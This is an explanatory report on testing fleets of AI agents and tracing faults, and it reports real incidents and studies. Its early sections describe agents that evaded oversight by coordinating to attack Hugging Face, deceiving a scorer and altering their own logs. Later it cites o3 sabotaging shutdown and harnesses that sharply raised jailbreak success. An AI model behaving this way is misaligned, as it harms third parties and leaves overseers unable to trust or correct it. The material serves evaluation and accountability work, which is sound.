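Several lines of research required an agent to risk failing its own task. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise because the result "saves hundreds". The first agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in, although Wijk and colleagues are not certain that it ran the experiment. Another agent also hesitated, because it had a very large budget left, but agreed after others told it to go ahead.

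These sacrifices are often smaller than they seem. Both agents believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing, and the second reasoned that its chances might be "already near zero". Other agents helped at a real risk to themselves, or worked on problems unrelated to their own task. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that relied on others' work without contributing, and found few explicit trades.

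The agent that devised one of the risky experiments backed out of it minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged that the danger to its task outweighed the small benefit to the group.

### Who joined and who refused

After an agent demonstrated a way to extract data from Hugging Face, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined. Most of the roughly 500 board users who took no part were therefore probably not active at the time, and should not be counted as having refused.

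Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. "However task impossible, peers doing it," one reasoned. "We should continue." At least one declined, calling the attack malicious activity it should avoid. Another continued to use stolen access but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked on the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access. It obeyed when another agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. Wijk and colleagues think the agent that vetoed the email probably took part in the attack. They found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

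The same weights therefore produced a founder, a coordinator, recruiters, volunteers and at least one refuser. The agents differed much more in the jobs they did than in whether they took part. The one clear refusal did not stop the other agents, so this case gives operators little reason to rely on some copies objecting to what the others do.

Later tests by OpenAI also suggest that a model's behaviour depends heavily on context. In preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, adding the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

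### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. They did not investigate the earlier message boards that OpenAI's agents had used in training since May, how the behaviour had developed, or the agents' later actions against OpenAI's own systems.

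Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The researchers could not rule out that Sol had misled them. Some of the attackers had also altered parts of their own records.

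The figures for how many agents used the board are better supported than the accounts of motives. In a random sample of 100 messages, Wijk and colleagues' software found the exact action that had sent 93 of them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues say they disclosed every removal that was important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called the terms of access extremely restrictive and argued for investigators with full editorial independence.

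### Why the agents cooperated

Impossible tasks partly explain which agents looked for help. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer also took part more often, though they had more time to find the board by chance. An impossible task gives an agent a reason to cheat, but it doesn't explain why the agent would use its budget to help others.

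This may be because OpenAI trained the models to work together. It later found that some models had occasionally used improvised channels during training when the official messaging tool was switched off, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. In one training run behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. This evidence comes only from OpenAI.

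A disposition shared by all copies could also have made cooperation easier. Agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because the sender and reader had the same or similar models and tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined in too, so cooperation didn't require identical weights. We can't tell from the 95-to-5 split which model was more inclined to join unless we know how many agents OpenAI launched on each.

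The timing is consistent with imitation, since hundreds of agents changed course after seeing others succeed, but the reasons they gave are more mixed. Wijk and colleagues had a model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It cited an interest in the scorer for 97 agents, an assignment or division of labour for 25, and a wish to help other agents for 21. The investigators did not check these labels carefully, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced it.

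The best-supported explanations are that agents searched for a way out because their tasks were impossible, and that so many chose the same one because of the board. Training to cooperate is a plausible link between the two. To separate its effect from that of a shared disposition, researchers would need to run the same tasks with agents from several developers, some trained to collaborate and some not.

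### Whether models favour their copies

Cooperation between copies doesn't require loyalty, although the agents on the board called each other "peers". *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told each model how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, and sampled every decision ten times.

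Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at higher similarity levels. GPT-4o, the oldest model, made mixed choices throughout. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

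Some models treated the similarity score as the probability, b, that the other player would make the same choice. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If the other player defects whenever it doesn't match, then:

- cooperating earns 3b on average
- defecting earns 1

Let b be the probability that the other player matches a model's choice. If a player that doesn't match always defects, cooperating earns more than defecting once b exceeds one third. If it does the opposite of the model's choice, defecting earns b + 5(1 − b), and cooperating earns more only when b exceeds five sevenths, or about 71%. A model that treats the other player's choice as fixed will defect even when b is 100%. In their written reasoning, the models mostly considered their own gain and rarely the total benefit.

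The models were also poor at judging how similar other models were to them. When they rated similarity themselves after reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated it as high. Gemini and Claude even responded to similarity scores that were random noise. Cooperation based on such judgements would extend well beyond real copies.

A separate problem is that an agent may favour a copy's writing when checking its draft. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), a paper on self-recognition in a repeated game about contributing to a common fund, cites the 2024 paper *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*.

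Even strong similarity guarantees little in a large group. Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium in which no agent gains by changing its strategy, given that each other agent would make the same change with probability b. For n agents, they prove:

each agent's shortfall ≤ R × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹)

The shortfall is measured against the best result the agents could get by all following the same strategy. R is the difference between an agent's highest and lowest possible payoffs. At b = 0.95, the shortfall is at most 5% of R for two agents and at most 92% for 50. These limits are worst cases, not forecasts, but the models also had much more difficulty cooperating in games with more than two players.

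### How errors spread through messages

The agents on the board shared a mistake that shaped most of their work. They concluded from the paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would examine their records and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI used no such check. Agents already had answers that would have passed, but they spent days trying to deceive the scorer. The board's founder passed this belief to its successor in the handover, and the successor organised much of the later research around it.

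Other errors did not last. One agent predicted, from very little evidence, when the agents' computing environments would next restart, but others soon showed that it was wrong. Agents could check such a prediction by seeing whether the restart happened on time. They could not easily learn how the scorer worked, because an agent's run normally ended when it submitted an answer. Wrong predictions still did some damage before they were disproved, as when one agent persuaded others to speed up an experiment.

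*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) tests a method for predicting how errors will spread through a group from how single agents respond. Across ten subject areas, the correlation between predicted and measured rankings averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, where 1 is an exact match. The predicted amounts were less reliable, with average errors between 0.02 and 0.49 depending on the subject. An operator could use such a method to find the weak points in a group, but not to promise a particular error rate. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models a simpler arrangement, a chain in which each agent builds on the previous one's output, and measures how false statements increase or decrease at each step.

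It is still an open question whether errors spread further among copies than among different models. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so if one accepts a false claim, the next is likely to accept it too. But copies can also stop an error more completely, because if one rejects a false claim, the others probably will too. In a mixed group, a single model that accepts the claim can keep repeating it.

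A shared notes file could have the same effect as the message board in the fleet of 600. If one of the 50 contract drafters wrongly records that a client has accepted a clause, the other 49 may treat the acceptance as settled. They can check the note only if it names its source document.

False instructions can spread just as false facts can. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, which let readers check who had sent an instruction but not whether it was a good one. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

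## What a test of one agent shows about its copies and variants

The operator of the 600 agents can't test every agent on every job, so it has to test some and infer how the rest will behave. It could test the base model and apply the results to every agent made from it, test each variant as a new system, or test the fleet as a whole, since some failures arise only when agents interact. In each case, it has to work out how much a test that finds no problems proves.

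### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose a contract drafter completes 300 test tasks without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, and an agent that fails more often has a smaller chance. If all 300 runs are clean, the operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. More generally, after n clean runs, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is known as the rule of three. A single failure in the 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

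A failure rate of 1% may be acceptable for one agent. If 600 agents with that rate each do one task per round, six fail per round on average. If their failures are independent, at least one agent fails in 99.8% of rounds, and more than 12 fail in fewer than one round in 100. But if every failure comes from a single shared trigger, such as a date format that all the agents misread, and the trigger appears in one round in 100, then all 600 agents fail in that round and none fail in the other 99. The average is still six, but the failures happen together, as they did for the 50 support agents with fully shared errors.

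A shared trigger also makes the test less informative. If the operator does all 300 runs in one afternoon on the same batch of documents, they belong to one round, and the test will show no failures 99% of the time even though the failure rate is 1%. The runs need to differ in whatever might trigger a failure, and the operator often doesn't know what that is.

Testing all 12 configurations this way takes 3,600 runs. Even so, if every configuration had a true failure rate of 1%, there would be a 45% chance that at least one passed. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 546 runs per configuration, or roughly 6,500 in total. None of these runs shows how drafters and checkers behave together.

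### Letting the base model's result carry over

Test results from one agent are most likely to hold for its strict copies. A test of one contract drafter applies to all 50, at least until their notes and conversations diverge.

European rules already allow something similar for related models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments that developers of advanced models can sign. One commitment, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), requires developers to have independent outsiders assess a model unless it is already proven comparably safe or they can't find suitable evaluators. Developers also don't need to publish summaries for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

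*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little more to do for them. This is a sensible use of a limited testing budget, because if the largest model can't help someone build a weapon, a smaller one trained in the same way probably can't either.

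The same reasoning fits adapters less well. The contracts adapter is supposed to be better than its base at contracts, and its training may have weakened the base's safeguards. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the comparison is based on benchmark results and on similarity in features such as architecture. An adapter could meet both criteria and still be unsafe, as Llama 3.3 70B was after Domingues and colleagues trained it on bad data.

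There is some direct evidence that results carry over when only the software around a model changes. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations on 120 cases, ten for each of 12 kinds of fault in their tools' responses. Two configurations ran on Gemini, with different methods of prompting it to reason and act. Each passed 96 cases, and their scores differed on only two kinds of fault, by one case each, so testing either one would have predicted the other's scores almost exactly. The other three configurations, which ran on other models, passed between 77 and 105 cases.

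Being in the same model family is a weaker reason to expect one model's test result to apply to another. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found that newer versions were safer in some families, but the size of the improvement varied between families.

Bad results also carry over to variants more reliably than good ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) treats a one-off test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better software around the model may bring out more. If the base model can write working malware, the operator should assume that every variant can too, until a test shows otherwise. A base model's failure is weaker evidence, because a variant with more training and better tools might still succeed.

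### When new software makes a different agent

The Gemini result concerned faulty tools, and tests with harmful requests can give very different results. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) put the same 50 requests to a model on its own and to agents built on it, without changing its weights. The requests asked for ways to make chemical compounds more harmful. The agents used five published harnesses, which are the prompts and software that turn a model into a scientific agent. An attack counted as successful if at least one of three answers to a request gave harmful help.

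Lee and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which rewrites each request in light of the model's previous answers. The table gives the change in the attacker's success rate, in percentage points, after adding each harness:

| Harness | GPT-5.2, direct request | GPT-5.5, direct request | GPT-6-Luna, direct request | GPT-5.5, adaptive attack | GPT-6-Luna, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
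| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | −2 | +58 | +22 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | +58 | +24 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | 0 | +54 | +26 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | +52 | +28 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | 0 | +36 | +6 |

GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on one of the 50 direct requests (2%) when used alone, and on 72% with DrugAgent. STELLA barely changed the results for direct requests, so an operator who tested only those would have judged it safe to add. Under the adaptive attack, however, STELLA raised GPT-5.5's rate from 2% to 54%. DrugAgent was by far the worst harness on direct requests but raised the rate least under the adaptive attack with these two models, so an operator can't rank the harnesses from one kind of test.

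The samples are small, so each request changes a result by two percentage points. GPT-5.5 judged all the answers, including its own, and Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once. They don't know which part of a harness causes the change. Still, a few misjudged answers can't explain increases of 36 points or more. Software can also make a model safer, as OpenAI's product instructions and software did in the company's experiments after the Hugging Face attack.

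In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) treat every variant of an agent as a new system, even when the change is small. If someone rewords a prompt or adds a tool, they argue, a tester is "effectively testing a different agent". OpenAI followed a similar principle when it gave ChatGPT agent its own safety report, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), although the agent belonged to the same family as its o3 model. The company still built on the controls it had developed for Operator, an earlier agent that used a web browser.

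The principle requires too much testing to apply strictly to a working fleet. An operator can rewrite a role prompt in a minute, but retesting the configuration takes 300 runs. An agent that keeps notes between sessions changes each time it adds a line, so it would never count as tested. Even an operator who could do all this retesting would be testing each agent separately.

### Failures that appear only in a group

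Reid and colleagues argue that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a second report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues go further and say that failures "do not decompose across individual agents". They conclude that an organisation has to govern and test the system of interacting agents as a whole.

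One of their examples comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A test of Sonnet alone might have recorded a harmless empty file, because the search depended on a shared folder and on other agents trusting it.

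The colliding robots in *Local Work, Global Progress* are another example, since a check of one agent's routes could not have revealed the collisions.

Tests of single agents are still useful because many group failures begin with one agent's mistake, although how far the mistake spreads depends on the group. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents. Tests of single agents might have caught some of the rest. They also cite an experiment with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, so testing the planner alone would have been worthwhile.

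In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues imagine five fraud-detection agents, all fine-tuned from one base model, that miss the same new kind of fraud and report high confidence because they agree. They suggest giving all five the same test cases and measuring how similar their answers are. Counting the errors they share is more useful, because similar answers may all be correct. The agents need to work on the same cases for this test, but they don't need to communicate.

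Full tests of a group are expensive. Reid and colleagues point out in the 2026 report that the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents. Each test also needs repeating, because the same starting point can lead to different results. The fleet's 12 configurations can form 78 kinds of pair, counting pairs from the same configuration, so testing each kind 300 times would take 23,400 runs. Groups of three would take 109,200. To show with 95% confidence that a shared trigger appears in fewer than 1% of rounds, the operator would need 300 clean and varied rounds of the whole fleet, or 180,000 agent runs. Testers usually simplify the simulation to save money, which makes the results weaker evidence about real work.

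Developers' own rules focus mainly on the model. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines its risk levels by what a model can do, although the highest level for cyberattacks includes a model equipped with tools. It sets no separate level for a group of agents or for a version that a customer has fine-tuned, so the operator of a fleet has to decide when its agents need new tests. OpenAI may change its approach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, its main internal safety policy, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test.

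### Deciding when to test again

A practical compromise is to apply an agent's test results to its copies and variants by default, but list in advance the changes that would invalidate them. Similarly, when OpenAI judges a model's risk acceptable, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for that judgment may no longer hold.

Lee and colleagues recommend retesting an agent whenever its base model, instructions, tools or orchestration change. Their results support retesting after harness changes in general, but can't show which of the changes matters most. The evidence for retesting after a change of weights is stronger, because Hahm and colleagues found that agents completed more of the harmful tasks after all eight of their ordinary fine-tuning runs.

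Memory belongs on the list too. As Reid and colleagues explain in 2025, an agent's decisions depend on its accumulated messages and experiences, so it may act completely differently after several rounds of work. The size of the group matters for the same reason, because each additional agent is another source of messages. For the fleet of 600, the list could be:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
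| New base model | All configurations, then groups of agents |
| New or retrained adapter | The three roles that use it, compared with the base model |
| New tool or permission | Every configuration that receives it, on tasks where it could cause harm |
| Rewritten role prompt | A short fixed set of cases, including harmful requests; all 300 if the results change |
| Growing memory | A sample of working agents with their current notes, at regular intervals |
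| More agents or new ways to communicate | Groups of the new size, with the new connections |

Nobody has shown that this exact division is enough. The short test for prompt changes carries the most risk, since rewording a prompt can change behaviour on a case outside the fixed set. The operator can reduce this risk by varying the wording during the original test. If small variations change the results, the operator should treat every later edit as major.

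Pooling results can also save money. Suppose the operator tests each of the 12 configurations 100 times instead of 300, for a total of 1,200 runs, and sees no failures. If the configurations do equal shares of the work, the fleet's average failure rate is below about 0.25% with 95% confidence. But the upper limit on the failure rate of any one configuration is about 3%, so the fleet's average could be low even if a bad bookkeeping prompt made one configuration fail far more often than the other 11. The operator might accept this for agents that answer questions and still run 300 tests on each configuration that can move money.

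### Comparing a variant with its base

A failure rate alone doesn't show whether the adapter caused the failures, so Lee and colleagues recommend keeping the original model for comparison and giving it the same requests. This is especially useful for downloaded adapters. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a supply-chain risk in which organisations reuse public fine-tuned models without repeating the original safety training, and it compares such models with matching versions of their bases.

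Using the same cases for both agents also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the base model fails 6 of 300 cases and the contracts adapter fails 12. If both agents fail four of the same cases, two are failed only by the base model and eight only by the adapter. The four shared failures provide no evidence about the effect of training, so the comparison depends on the other ten. If training had made no difference, each of the ten would be equally likely to be a failure by either agent. A split of eight to two or wider, in either direction, would then happen by chance 11% of the time. The adapter has failed twice as often, but this is still weak evidence that it is worse. The operator should test more cases like those only the adapter failed before drawing a conclusion.

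Training also introduces chance variation. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprisingly large differences in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. A training recipe can therefore look safe in one comparison even though the next adapter made with it is unsafe. An operator that plans to retrain every month could train three versions of an adapter and compare each with the base model to see how much the results vary, but it would still have to test the version it deploys.

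The comparison should also record refusals separately from failed attempts, because an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails may succeed after its next upgrade.

### Adding agents in stages

Reid and colleagues recommend testing groups of agents in four stages: simple simulations, tests in a realistic but sealed environment, a small pilot with real work, and full deployment with monitoring. In 2026 they added that testers should start with few agents and few permitted actions. The operator could begin with one drafter and one checker, then test one agent from each of the 12 configurations, then 60 agents, and finally all 600. At each stage, it would compare the results with those from the previous stage and investigate any difference before adding more agents.

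Because simulations leave out much of what happens in real work, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. A rate of 0.2% and a factor of 5 give an estimate of 1%. This doesn't work if the simulation produces no failures, since five times zero is zero, but the operator could start from the rule-of-three limit instead. After 300 clean runs that limit is 1%, and a factor of 5 raises it to 5%. The choice of factor is a judgement about how realistic the simulation is, rather than a measurement.

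Pilots can miss problems that appear in the finished system. People usually supervise a pilot more closely, and they may quietly fix coordination problems that later go uncorrected. A pilot may also be too small to reveal some problems. The message board in the Hugging Face incident grew from a request by one agent among tens of thousands. A pilot with 12 agents might never have produced that request or a reply to it.

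Slow changes are harder to catch in a test of any size. Agents can gradually adapt to each other's habits, so the operator should let some tests run for days without resetting the agents.

### Planting faults

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in live use, so testers cause them deliberately. This practice is older than language models. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which applies it to agents, traces one version to Netflix, whose engineers introduced failures into working systems to see whether they would recover.

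Testers can delay a message, corrupt a subagent's report, make a service unavailable or have two tools return contradictory results. Reid and colleagues recommend measuring whether the group contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers from it. Normal and faulty runs are hard to compare if the logs record them in different forms. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can target one agent or one channel and records the faulty step in the same form as the normal one.

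The results of *AgentCheck* suggest that faults in data quality deserve the most attention. Across its five configurations, agents passed an average of 9.2 of 10 cases when a tool failed to run properly or the fault concerned security, but only 4.8 of 10 when the data was bad. Bad data may look like any other answer, so it is harder to notice than a crash. The fleet's operator could test for this by planting a false note about an accepted clause in the drafters' shared file and counting how many of the 50 drafters rely on it without opening the source document.

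A planted fault measures what happens once something has gone wrong, so the operator also needs an estimate of how often that happens:

rate of harm = (rate of the fault) × (share of planted faults that cause harm)

If false notes appear once in 10,000 tasks and 30 of 100 planted notes lead to a bad contract, the expected rate is three bad contracts per 100,000 tasks. Ruling out that rate through ordinary testing would take about 100,000 runs without a bad contract. Testing with 100 planted notes can therefore reveal a weakness that ordinary testing would almost certainly miss. However, the once-in-10,000 estimate has to come from work records, and it is little better than a guess for a fault nobody has yet seen.

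The same method can test the people who supervise agents. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known errors into the work that people approve. The operator can then compare how many errors reviewers catch at their normal workload and with plenty of time. If they catch nine in ten with plenty of time but only four in ten at their normal workload, hiring more reviewers may do more good than another round of agent tests.

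### Watching for failures that come together

Once the fleet is working, every round adds 600 observations, twice as many as the original test of one configuration. These can show whether failures are independent, as the rule of three assumes. If they are independent and the failure rate is 1%, the number of failures per round has a standard deviation of about 2.4. A correlation of just 0.01 between any two agents would raise it to about 6.4. A round with 20 failures would be almost impossible if failures were independent, but would happen occasionally with that correlation. The operator should therefore track how much the number of failures varies from round to round as well as its average.

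Knowing which agents failed also helps to locate the cause. If all 20 failures in one round occur among the 150 agents that use the contracts adapter, the adapter is the obvious candidate, but the cause could also be the documents, since those agents all read the same kind.

The monitor must be able to recognise the agents' failures, so it should run on a different base model. Fixed rules also help, such as checking that totals add up, as do regular human checks of random samples.

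Even a good monitor can't warn of a rare shared trigger in advance, because the count stays at zero until the round in which everything fails. The operator can limit the damage by giving a new adapter or prompt to a few agents first, so that a fault in the update doesn't reach the whole fleet. This doesn't help with a trigger in the incoming work, such as a new invoice format that reaches all the bookkeeping agents on the same morning. For that, Reid and colleagues suggest a period in which the operator can still cancel actions and return the system to its last good state. If the company holds payments for an hour before sending them, it can still stop 150 identical mistakes, provided someone notices them in that time.

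## Telling agents apart after something goes wrong

Suppose a bookkeeping agent pays $40,000 on a forged invoice, and nobody notices within the hour. The agent had forked itself at noon, so a second agent has the same conversation from that morning in its context. The first agent had also asked a contracts agent whether the supplier was genuine, and the contracts agent had said yes. The operator has to decide which of the 600 agents to stop, and that depends on what the operator counts as one agent.

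### Four ways to count

An agent could be a set of weights, a single instance, a group with a common goal, or everything that answers to one principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. For the forged invoice, these give four different responses:

| One agent is | Agents to stop | What to recall |
|---|---|---|
| a set of weights | The 150 with the bookkeeping adapter | The adapter |
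| an instance | The one that paid | Its conversation and notes |
| a group with a common goal | The payer, its fork and the contracts agent, if they were working together | The messages and files they shared |
| everything under one principal | All 600 | The company's permission to let agents make payments |

The weights matter most for repairs, because retraining one adapter changes 150 agents at once. The instance matters for evidence. The principal matters for compensation, because the client who lost the money needs to claim it from someone who can pay. The group matters for deterring agents from doing the same again, but it is the hardest to identify.

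Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain the problem of deterrence. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty, so the law has to treat the twins as two agents. But if both are happy as long as one of them gets her way, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty did, and the law has to treat them as one.

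It is unclear which twins the copies of a model resemble. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt added that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their concern to their copies. But the added text also made the shutdown sound more final, so the test doesn't separate concern for copies from a reaction to that finality.

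### What an agent ID records

To act on any of these answers, the operator has to know which weights, conversation, helpers and principal were behind the payment. An agent ID is a label meant to provide this information. In the 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues, it consists of an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier has two parts:

system identifier : instance identifier

All instances of a system share the first part of their ID, and each has its own second part. Chan and colleagues would begin with three attributes: the system card, which is the developer's description of the system and its tests; a database of past incidents; and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it. They would include the user's identity only where the stakes are high.

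For a payment, the ID could work as follows:

1. The company running the agent issues an ID when the instance starts, and signs it with a secret cryptographic key.
2. The agent's software sends the ID to the bank with the payment order.
3. The bank checks the signature, which shows who issued the ID, and checks that the ID belongs to the agent sending the order.
4. The bank reads the attributes, decides whether to accept the order, and stores the ID with the payment.
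5. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the bank reports the ID to the company, which can stop that instance.

Both checks in step 3 are necessary. A signature exposes a forged ID, but an attacker could still attach a genuine ID to the wrong agent. To prevent this, Chan and colleagues suggest binding the ID cryptographically to each of the agent's outputs.

Banks and websites already issue access tokens to software, but a token usually identifies a user or device to one service. Revoking a malfunctioning agent's token doesn't stop the agent from moving on to another service. If each agent had its own ID, several services could report the same agent.

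*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds memory and available tools to the 2024 definition of an instance, which was based on the user and history. It compares an instance to a running program on a computer. Including memory and tools helps with the forged invoice, because the fault may lie in the agent's notes or permissions rather than in that day's conversation.

Identity binding means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent. The link need not be public. Anyone can read a car's number plate, but only certain authorities can look up the owner. A trusted intermediary could similarly hold the names behind agent IDs.

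### Forks and subagents

The paying agent and its fork have the same history until noon, when the fork was created. If an attacker planted a false instruction at 11 o'clock, both agents have it, but if the attacker planted it at one o'clock, only one does. With a single ID for both, investigators would blame the fork for a payment it didn't make, while two unconnected IDs would hide the agents' shared history. Chan and colleagues proposed separate IDs with a link to the common ancestor, which avoids both problems. An investigator can follow that link to the same records whether the fork's own history officially starts in the morning or at noon.

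Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) make a similar proposal in *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI*. A copied or forked agent would get a new ID that records its parent. Each run of a short-lived agent would also get a new ID, even if the run lasts only seconds. A subagent would carry a signed credential naming the agent that started it.

Chan and colleagues' 2024 example of a telephone scam shows how such links would help. A user tells an agent to run the scam, and the agent starts subagents at several AI companies to make the calls. The telephone company stores each subagent's ID with its call records. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the subagents to the original agent, then use the AI company's logs to identify the user. The police could also trace internet addresses, so in this case the IDs might only save time. But addresses are less dependable,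 because they can change and several people can share one.

### How far the proposals have got

Bengio, Clare and colleagues reviewed these schemes in the *International AI Safety Report* in November 2025. They found that the schemes were still at an early stage of development, and said it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale. Cost, integration with existing systems and resistance to tampering were unresolved.

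The components are much more mature. Digital signatures and limited access tokens already protect bank transfers and office software. Huang and colleagues have published demonstration software for their ID, but an ID is of little use until banks, websites and other companies' agents recognise it. An operator can introduce IDs within its own fleet without waiting for outsiders to recognise them. One reason it might do so is the July 2026 incident, in which agents started signing their messages only after one had posted under another's name.

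### Where the trail can break

An attacker can steal an ID, and a user can lend one. An innocent company may then have to prove that its agent did not make a payment that carries the agent's ID. For this reason, Chan and colleagues advised in 2024 against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

Users can also break the links between agents. Someone who pastes an old conversation into a new session creates a fork that no software records. People who run an openly published model on their own computers have no company to issue IDs. Services could refuse agents without IDs, but that would also shut out legitimate users, so Chan and colleagues preferred to limit what such agents can do.

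Records can be false as well as missing. A signature shows that nobody has changed a log entry since it was signed, but an agent that controls its own log can sign a false entry. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face altered parts of their own records. The operator should therefore have separate software write the log and store it where the agents can't reach it.

Short-lived agents may be gone before anyone investigates. In Arbel and colleagues' story about the household assistant that copies itself to fix a slow connection, the FBI arrives three months later because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. Investigators could use an ID in the log to confirm that such an agent had existed, but not to find out what it had read.

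The operator can solve this by keeping the conversations. If the 600 agents each handle 20 tasks a day and start a new instance for every task, they produce about 4.4 million conversations a year. At 50,000 tokens each, that is a little under a terabyte of text, which is cheap to store. Confidentiality is the harder problem, because the archive would contain every client's invoices and contracts.

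### Tracing the fault to a component

Even a complete and accurate set of IDs shows which components an agent used, not which of them caused the payment. Huang and colleagues' ID includes the software version and a hash of the model's weights. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. For the fleet, the operator would need separate hashes for the base, the adapter, the role prompt and the notes as they stood when the agent paid. It could then rebuild the agent and replace one component at a time to test which one caused the payment.

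Suppose it gives each version the forged invoice 100 times, with these results:

| Version | Times it pays |
|---|---|
| The agent as it was | 64 |
| Without its notes and earlier conversation | 61 |
| With a different role prompt | 59 |
| With the adapter switched off | 4 |

These invented figures point to the adapter. If removing the notes and conversation had reduced the count to 4 instead, they would have pointed to the agent's memory.

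The operator can test the base by running it alone and with each of the other three adapters. If all of these versions usually pay, the base is probably at fault. The operator can't test it by swapping in a different base under the same adapter, because an adapter fits only the base it was trained on.

Replacing one component at a time can mislead the operator when two components together caused the failure. A planted note may tell the agent to skip a check, and the adapter may have made the agent more likely to obey. Removing either prevents the payment, so both are part of the cause. A fault in an adapter may also appear only with prompts that resemble its training data, as it did in models that Dubiński and colleagues trained partly on insecure code. Changing the role prompt would then stop the payments, and the operator could wrongly blame the old prompt. The operator can check by running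 the old prompt on the base model without the adapter.

### Who else needs attention

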